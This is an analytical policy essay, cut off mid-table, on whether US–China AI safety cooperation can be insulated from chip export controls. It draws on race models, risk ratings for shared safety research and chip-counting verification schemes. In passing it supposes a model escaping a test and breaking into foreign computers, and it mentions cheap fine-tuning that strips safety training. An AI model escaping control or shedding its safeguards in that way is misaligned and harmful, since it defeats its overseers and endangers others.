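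AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports on a television interview Bessent gave ten days later, just after the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to chips. He welcomed the new limits and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that competition would not affect it.

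That agreement is easy to keep apart from the chip contest, because honoring it requires no chips and no exchange of secrets. But it is closer to military rivalry than Bessent suggested. A force that waits for a human decision may act more slowly than one that does not, and neither country has an obvious way to check what the other's commanders do.

Bessent has also given a reason for the talks that does not fit very well with the idea that safety work can be kept apart from the chip contest. In May 2026 he called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead in AI and said that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If China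 is willing to talk because of the American lead, and chip controls protect that lead, then the controls and the talks are connected. If the two were strictly separate, the talks would be expected to go on whether Washington tightened or relaxed the controls.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, pursued the same two policies together. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said the Biden team had built the first Trump administration's technology restrictions into "a full strategy", and that he was surprised when Trump later moved the other way on chips. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach was to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest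 dangers. Support for keeping safety work separate from the chip contest therefore comes from both parties. But Sullivan and Bessent both helped to run the restrictions, and they have as much reason to say that these did not harm cooperation as Beijing has to say that they harmed it greatly.

The most precise version of this case comes from outside government. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would confine the talks to shared technical problems: cyber threats, misuse related to weapons, and failures of reliability. It would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. It proposes a modest exchange of good practice, with nothing to negotiate. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, likewise urges Washington to reject any "chips for safety" trade, in which it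 would ease controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The boundary is hard to maintain even in a written proposal. MacCarthy proposes elsewhere that models that pass an independent audit be allowed to circulate in both countries, which would bring access to models back into the discussion.

Some former officials defend the talks as a source of information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, who called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said talks let Americans see where China is going with AI and where it succeeds or fails, and asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade a sceptical Congress, but it would also give a Chinese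 delegate who read it good reason to say as little as possible.

### Which dangers the two countries share

Safety work can be kept apart from the chip contest only if it addresses dangers that threaten both countries and that neither would want to inflict on the other. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Werbach (2025) argues that the most advanced models pose such dangers. Such a model could cause a catastrophe by accident or help a terrorist cause one, and both governments want AI to behave as its makers intended.

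Werbach also points out that not every AI risk can be separated from the rivalry. AI that finds unknown software flaws, recruits spies through skilled persuasion or disrupts an enemy's AI is threatening in hostile hands, but it is valuable to armies and intelligence services, so neither country is likely to give it up. The same model may serve a criminal gang and a military cyber unit, so the governments could warn each other about the gang while each kept using similar models against the other. Talks kept apart from the chip contest would therefore be limited to accidents, loss of control and misuse by people who work for neither state.

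Oxford researchers looked for common ground within these limits in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. They reviewed more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and excluded topics that were too sensitive or bound up with existing disputes. Testing was one of the topics that remained. But according to another version of the study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Chinese evaluations focus less than American ones on capabilities that matter for national security and more on politically sensitive content. Because the researchers excluded topics already in dispute, the study shows only which subjects could be insulated today, and those subjects may become disputed later.

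In *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and Grace Werner argue that the United States should cooperate with China on catastrophic risks while competing with it. They expect China to develop very powerful AI whatever Washington does, because export controls only delay it. Yet they reject any simple rule of competing on capability and sharing everything about safety, since the two are "deeply intertwined".

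### What a rival could learn from safety research

A single method can make an AI system both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers, and its developers train it to produce answers that get better ratings. Developers can use this to discourage dangerous replies, but it also makes the model better at doing what users want. Two companies that worked together to improve RLHF for safety would both have better products.

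*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four risks:

- Joint work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. This is the risk with RLHF.
- It may help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead, by handing over a technique or resources that the rival lacked.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology. Estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
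- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software or by misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Their ratings are below.

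| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

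Protocols are the safety work best suited to cooperation because the people who write them mostly record what both sides already know. An incident channel needs such a protocol, since officials have to agree what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and what the warning should contain. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests, which can make a protocol less scientific.

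Verification is highly technical, but it confirms a claim about a model without improving the model. For example, proving that a training run used a certain amount of compute does not show anyone how to train a better one. The risks come from how the checking is done. An inspector in a data centre may learn about its security, and a partner helping to build the checking system could leave a hidden flaw that lets its own side cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

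Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to draw out the most a model can do. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". The instruction is useful in a test, and developers have since built it into some products. Anyone who has a test can also aim for a higher score on it, which is dangerous if the test measures skill at attacking computers. These problems hardly arise when testers look for false or biased answers.

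Shared infrastructure can be used for almost anything, so a partner could divert it to other work. Bucknall and colleagues add that the diversion would be easier to detect on a shared system.

None of the sixteen ratings is higher than moderate, which helps the case for insulation. But the ratings are judgements reached by argument, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might worry more about verification, especially if it relied on American-designed chips that report how their owners use them. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. A protocol can be harmless to share because it is too vague to change what anyone does, so governments can't decide where to begin from a ranking by risk alone.

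### RAND's narrower line

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025) recommends that Washington avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss how institutions manage risk. Suitable subjects would include "red lines" (levels of capability or dangerous behaviour that warrant special concern), how to run a government safety institute, and incident reporting. China has something to offer on incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

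RAND gives two specific reasons for caution. Developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability into another model. And although people study the inner workings of AI models mainly to make them safer, this research has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, but they suit developers who have few chips, including Chinese companies under export controls. In such a case, a discovery from safety research would partly make up for the chips that Washington withheld, and safety cooperation would no longer be separate from export controls.

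The commentary also raises a problem that remains even if nothing leaks. Better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster. If American help made Chinese AI more reliable, China might use it more widely, including in weapons and critical infrastructure, and become a stronger competitor. US officials once refused to share nuclear safety devices with Pakistan for a similar reason.

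Suppose that a new method halves the chance of an accident each time a system is used, and that operators then use the system three times as often. The expected number of accidents rises to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times what it was. If they use it only 50% more often, the number falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times what it was. The worry therefore depends on how much unreliability now limits use, which RAND does not estimate. It also applies to safety research within one country, yet nobody concludes that American companies should stop making their models reliable. So it can't be a decisive reason to withhold safety methods from China, though it is a reason to be careful with systems close to weapons.

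RAND considers the reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the top laboratories becomes much faster. At the time, the commentary's American writers could say that the United States "quite clearly" led on technical safety. Chinese models have since come much closer to the best American ones, so there is probably less to give away, but each month of lead may be worth more.

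RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but not about verification, which RAND's rule would exclude as technical. Bucknall and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the test should be whether the knowledge would help someone build a stronger model. A method for proving how much compute a company used would not, however difficult the mathematics. By contrast, "good practice in testing" sounds harmless but could include the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities.

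### Four items, from safest to riskiest

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to specific things an American official might consider sharing with China. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate the four items below, but much of their reasoning applies to them.

A definition of a dangerous capability is the safest kind of safety work for the two countries to share. For example, they could define a model as dangerous if it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a known pathogen. This definition would not improve anyone's models, contains no secrets, and cannot hide a backdoor. Each government may try to word it to cover the other's models but not its own, which would threaten the definition's usefulness more than national security. A very precise definition is riskier to share because an exact threshold can reveal which steps in making a weapon experts consider hardest.

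Incident warnings can also be kept mostly separate from the chip contest. If an American model escaped from a test and started breaking into computers abroad, a message giving the time, the addresses involved and the signs of an intrusion would help Chinese engineers stop it without telling them how to build such a model. But the message would reveal that an American laboratory had a model able to do this. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure" and treats it separately from "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems. The sender can limit the disclosure by including only what the recipient needs to respond. The recipient also needs some way to check the warning, since it could be false or misleading.

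A test set for biological misuse is considerably riskier to share. It might contain several hundred questions and tasks, with correct answers, that show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The answers are hazardous, and the choice of questions shows what specialists regard as the real obstacles. A developer could train a model on the set, and a thief could sell it to people whom both governments fear. The two sides could get some of the benefit without handing the set over. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments where testers can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. The testers would need access to the other side's model, which is easy where a Chinese company has published the weights and much harder with a closed American model.

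In the chip contest, the riskiest item to share is a training method that makes a model more reliable. A system that makes fewer mistakes over a long task is safer, but it is also worth more to a company or an army. Sharing a method that the other side lacks would directly help it catch up, and the recipient could not separate the safety from the capability. The method would reveal less about biology or national defences than the test set, so a government that feared terrorists more than losing its lead would rank the test set as riskier.

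In this ordering, the knowledge that would do most to make a rival's AI safe is often the hardest to separate from the competition. Definitions and warnings help governments recognise danger and respond to it, while a better training method might prevent the accident. The alert channel on Bessent's agenda is near the safe end of the ordering, but "best practices" for testing could mean anything from a list of who must approve a release to the test questions themselves.

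### Whether insulation can last

Even a harmless exchange requires both governments to take part willingly, and critics doubt that they will continue to. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, official talks on AI tend to stall over restrictions and sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at the 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Sullivan says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

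Beijing can also object that an agenda without export controls favors the United States, which imposed most of the restrictions. Such an agenda omits China's main complaint but keeps America's main worries. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argued that the talks "must be insulated" from the economic contest because existential risks should not be used as leverage. It also reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Leaving chips out of the talks would not address that concern.

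The talks also face threats besides the contest over chips. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Geneva dialogue. The governments still had not resumed it shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that September because, by his own account, he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who thinks safety measures slow his country down may neglect the talks even without a trade dispute.

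Those who would keep safety work separate reply that every agreement between rivals depends on their leaders, including one that trades chips for safety, and that good design can make such agreements less fragile. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects and possibly a working group. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. RAND adds that specialists who already know one another can cooperate more easily when a need arises. If Washington and Beijing cannot work together at all, Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia laboratories, suggests that the US turn to Britain and Japan to continue work on international governance.

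The stronger argument for separation is that some safety cooperation serves each government's own interests. A government that warns its rival about a runaway model also protects itself, because the rival might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Neither side gains much by cutting off such warnings during a trade dispute. A limit on training compute would be far more likely to become tied to such a dispute. Separation is therefore most plausible for small exchanges that both sides would want even when relations are poor.

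The events of November 2026 are consistent with the view that safety work can be kept apart from the chip contest. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access on a Monday, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that Thursday, the day the rule took effect. According to Bessent, they still agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But both presidents also had a tariff truce to protect that week, which may have mattered more to them than any principle of keeping chips and safety apart.

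## The case that chip controls make an agreement more likely

Bessent's statement that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead is close to another view of the restrictions. Its supporters agree with Beijing that chips and safety are connected, but they think the connection makes an agreement more likely. Some want to offer access to chips in exchange for cooperation, or threaten to cut it off. Others value the controls because a longer American lead would give developers time to take precautions. A further argument is that inspectors could enforce an agreement by counting advanced chips and locating them, because so few companies can make such chips.

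These arguments conflict. Washington gives up part of its lead if it sells China chips in exchange for a commitment, but if it never sells them, China has a stronger reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find much harder to count.

### Chips as something to trade

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for such a trade, borrowing from the rules on nuclear technology. An international agency would check how each country regulates its most advanced AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export the most advanced chips to any country without the agency's certificate. The plan builds on today's export controls but would let countries that met the standard buy the chips.

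Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed something similar in June 2026. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries, then gradually admit other countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Joining would require far more of China than Belfield's plan, because members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Beijing could agree to test models for dangerous abilities without changing how it governs the country, but it could not so easily agree to this condition. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and was no longer suggesting a trade.

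In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will not accept any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. But Washington can cut off only what it still sells. By this reasoning, the H200 sales that BIS began to consider in January 2026 gave Washington leverage, and the November rule on remote access used up some of it. Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia also limits how much a threat to cut off chips could hurt.

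Whether Beijing would accept an offer of chips in exchange for a safety commitment depends on how much it values the chips, how much it would give up by making the commitment, and how likely Washington is to keep its word. If there is a one-in-two chance that Washington will do so, China gains from the deal only if the chips are worth more than twice what it gives up. Washington's record doesn't suggest that the chance is very high. Its reversals over the H20 chip and the rule on affiliates show that the controls are negotiable, but also that one official can withdraw a concession that another has made.

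There is no public record of Washington offering to relax chip controls in return for commitments on AI safety, even after the Chinese delegation raised the controls at the Geneva meeting in 2024. None of the main conditions that BIS set for H200 sales required buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

Washington has traded controls for something other than AI safety, though. In the truce of November 2025, it shelved its rule on affiliates while China suspended its broadest controls on rare earths. This is good evidence that export controls can win concessions. But AI safety has to compete with other goals for those concessions, because Washington can give up a control only once and the needs of manufacturers short of rare earths will usually be more urgent.

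Some proposals would offer China American restraint instead of chips. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that Amodei would support pausing the most advanced development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also calls for China to reciprocate if the United States slows down.

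Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that American developers should move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious. Washington would then try very hard to negotiate. The developers would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. Tighter chip controls would mainly be a fallback in this plan.

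### A longer lead and time for safety

Amodei, a more prominent figure, supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead has room to slow down. In February 2025 ChinaTalk asked him how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. He answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched. In September 2026 he argued that democracies can slow their development only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects (reported in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*).

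Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Anthropic had published two scenarios for 2028 in May 2026. In the more favourable one, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip rules, cracks down on distillation and promotes exports of American AI infrastructure. American companies then gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about as long as the delay Amodei wants, but Anthropic presents it as something Washington still has to secure.

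Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If he is right, a longer lead can't replace an agreement, though it might provide time to negotiate one.

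A given lead may allow a longer slowdown than Amodei's rule suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. If the lead is six months and each month of American delay also delays China by half a month, the United States could slow down by twelve months before China caught up. In general, a lead of L months allows a slowdown of L / (1 − k) months, where k is the share of the delay that passes to China.

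Chinese companies that learn from American models through distillation reduce the American lead, but they also depend on American progress. If Washington stopped this distillation, the American lead would probably grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the relation between leads and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

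Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by d and has chosen safety s. The follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works safely with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
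- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and can expect almost s − d.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses s = min(1, d/e), as Armstrong and colleagues also found. The table shows three cases.

| Lead (d) | Follower's enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
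|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

If chip controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and change nothing else, the chance of disaster halves. But if the controls also double the follower's enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, disaster becomes more likely than it was before the controls. The net effect depends on which of the two grows by the larger proportion. Here the lead grew by half, so the gain would disappear once enmity had also grown by half, to 0.6.

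The formula uses the follower's enmity, e, because the follower decides whether to gamble. In the US–China case, e measures how bad Beijing would consider an American victory. Arguments for a longer American lead may raise e. In his June essay, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed that comparison would put e close to 1.

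*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the reaction to the September essay. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Such statements are a poor measure of enmity, and the two governments still agreed on the incident channel later that month. But the statements make it hard to assume that tighter controls would leave enmity (e) unchanged.

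The model also shows that more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67% on average, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts its precautions. When neither team knows any capability, the size of the lead doesn't affect either team's choice. A longer lead makes the leader safer, in the way the table shows, only if the follower knows that it is behind.

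Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about which of them leads in AI. Bauschard asks what leading means, since one country might have the better model for mathematics while the other has AI working in more factories. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so each side may believe it is ahead.

The number of teams also complicates the argument. In the model, d is the distance between the leader and the second-place team, and an American company's closest rival may be another American company. Chip controls do not lengthen a lead over an American rival. OpenAI and Anthropic may feel less enmity towards each other than either feels towards a Chinese winner, but a very small d can still result in low safety. Amodei's plan addresses this separately by asking companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on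 the rate of progress. He notes that some forms of coordination would raise legal difficulties and need government support.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is simple and omits much that matters here. It has one race with one winner, whose work nobody can steal. The leader uses its whole advantage for safety, whereas in reality a company might prefer profit and a government might prefer weapons. The follower also cannot attack in the model, but Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American companies' work if it thought they were nearing human-level AI. A longer lead is never harmful in the model, but in practice a very long one could make China think it was running out of time to act.

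The model also leaves out negotiations. It describes when a leader can be careful without an agreement, so it gives much stronger support to the claim that a lead helps safety than to the claim that a lead helps diplomacy. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way for teams to escape the race. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging into joint projects, and chip controls make all three harder.

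### Whether the controls have widened the gap

The American lead in computing hardware is large. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China about 15%. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the lead to American and allied innovation and to the export controls that protect it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI.

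Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Xiao, whom Stan also quotes, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models. The controls have very probably raised the five-to-one ratio, since they stopped Chinese companies from buying chips they wanted. Nobody knows by how much, because American companies also had a head start and a great deal of money.

The lead in models is much smaller. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. He said that whether China stayed near the frontier would depend on getting many more chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since come close to the frontier too.

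Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs get around the controls through smuggled chips, rented American compute in foreign data centres, and distillation. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Gomes describes a smuggling network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips.

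Chinese companies have also learned to do more with the chips they have. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's weakened H800. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider pattern by counting "forks" of projects involving language models. A fork is a copy of a public software project that a programmer makes in order to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

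Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less compute. The timing does not prove that the controls caused either this shift or the jump in forks. Chinese AI was growing quickly anyway, and the release of a popular model in the same weeks could have produced a similar jump. The shift towards efficiency is harder to attribute to other causes, because companies short of chips would be expected to make it.

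Open models also help China to keep up because a Chinese company that publishes its weights can benefit from improvements that people make elsewhere, including in the United States. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that other developers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further for particular tasks. The best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, especially among smaller models.

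This evidence suggests the controls have preserved a gap in hardware without producing a comparable gap in models. Supporters can reply that nobody has yet tried strict controls, since Washington allowed some chip sales and began to restrict remote access only in November 2026. They can also argue that hardware will matter more as AI systems take over research, because a company with five times as many chips could run five times as many artificial researchers. Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions. In the race model, this means the controls have so far had only a modest effect on d, so even a modest rise in enmity could cancel it.

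China's own chip production is growing too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Neither figure includes other Chinese chipmakers, and Huawei may miss its target. But each chip China makes for itself lowers V in the bargaining condition, so Washington may get less for relaxing its controls in 2028 than it could have in 2024.

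### What inspectors could count

An agreement to limit AI development is worth little if either side can train a forbidden model in secret. Trained models are easy to copy and hide, whereas a very large training run needs buildings, electricity and many thousands of chips. Belfield argues that the chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear materials, because fewer companies can produce them. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group regulates has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many of the steps in making an AI chip can each be performed by only one to three companies.

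If every advanced chip came from this one supply chain, inspection could work roughly as follows:

1. The factory gives each chip a unique number and reports how many it has made. Inspectors can compare the report with the records of the few companies that supply memory and other essential parts.
2. A registry records the first owner of each chip. Every later sale has to appear there too.
3. Inspectors visit data centres, choose numbers from the registry at random and ask to see those chips. They also look for signs of tampering.
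4. Data centres report how heavily they use their chips, without revealing what the chips compute. Inspectors can test these reports by sending coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody has declared.
5. Inspectors subtract the chips they can account for, including verified scrap, from the number made. The remainder sets an upper limit on secret training.

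If the registry is complete, an inspector can probably detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 1% of the registered chips have gone missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random from the registry has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing, because 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. The required sample is almost the same for a hundred thousand chips as for ten million.

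The number of unaccounted-for chips from the last step limits how much training a cheat could do. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, takes about 2.9 million H200-days if the chips work at 40% of their maximum speed, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With 3,000 unaccounted-for chips, the same run would take more than two and a half years.

Even this system has gaps. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for the scheme. A limit on chips would need regular tightening as developers learned to do more with each chip. It would also miss most fine-tuning, which can remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

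Export controls make some chips harder to count. A company that has bought smuggled chips can't declare them without admitting the offence, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. More generally, Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity out of auditors' sight. Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia under an American supplier's contract leave more records for Washington than companies that buy them from smugglers.

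### What they lose when there are two supply chains

If the count includes chips made in China, the first step becomes the weak one, because Chinese factories would supply the production figures and serial numbers, and the Chinese government could order them to leave some out. Random checks would not reveal the omission, because an inspector could find all 300 chips in the sample even if a batch had never entered the registry.

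The figures for Huawei already show the size of the problem. Kessler's ceiling for 2025 was 200,000 chips, while Bloomberg's report implied about 300,000 of one model. The two are not strictly comparable, but suppose that inspectors were similarly unsure about 100,000 chips, each with half the computing power of an H200. Those chips would equal 50,000 H200s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. This uncertainty covers only one company in one year, and it would accumulate over time.

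Inspectors would also lose much of the benefit of features built into the chips. Gomes favours "attestation", in which a chip produces a trustworthy record of its activity, and related proposals would let a chip prove its location or limit unapproved work. With a single supply chain, companies could add these features to all new chips, though older chips would remain a problem for years. Chinese chips would have them only if Beijing agreed, and American inspectors would have to trust hardware designed in China. The penalty for cheating would also be weaker, because Belfield's agreement relies on cutting off a violator's chip supply.

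Some evidence would remain, because very large data centres are hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. But a site with 29,000 H200s might need only about 45 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip with its cooling and other equipment. An ordinary commercial data centre can use that much, and satellites could find the site without showing what was inside.

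The controls are only partly responsible for the second supply chain. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that American restrictions pushed China towards domestic substitutes. They also note that China had already made technological self-reliance a priority in its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, before the first broad chip controls. China would probably have built its own industry under looser rules, but more slowly, because its companies would have had less reason to buy inferior domestic chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. The policy most damaging to verification would drive Chinese buyers away from American chips while leaving Chinese factories free to make replacements.

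A single supply chain controlled by the United States and its allies would not satisfy China either, because Beijing would have to accept their records of how many chips American companies had received. Beijing would worry about secret AI training in the United States at least as much as Washington worries about it in China. Both governments would need access to the production records, or an international agency they both trusted to keep them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. If Chinese chips make up a large share of the total by the time the two sides want an agreement, those measures will have to include foreign inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and Beijing will probably ask for the same access to the factories that supply Nvidia.

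## Official US–China talks before and after each change in chip policy

If Beijing made cooperation on AI safety depend on access to chips, talks should have stopped after Washington tightened its controls and resumed after it relaxed them. The two governments have held so few official talks on AI that it is easy to compare the dates of all of them with the changes in chip rules.

The table lists the main changes in US chip policy since October 2022 and the official AI talks and agreements in the six months after each.

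| Date | Change in US chip policy | Direction | Official AI talks in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips | Tighter | None; the two governments had never held any |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Controls reach the weaker A800 and H800 | Tighter | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration (Nov); Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold AI talks (15 Nov). The talks open in Geneva on 14 May 2024, four weeks after the six months end |
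| 2 Dec 2024 | New controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Tighter | None; the statement on nuclear weapons came 16 days before the rule |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | None |
| Apr 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter | None |
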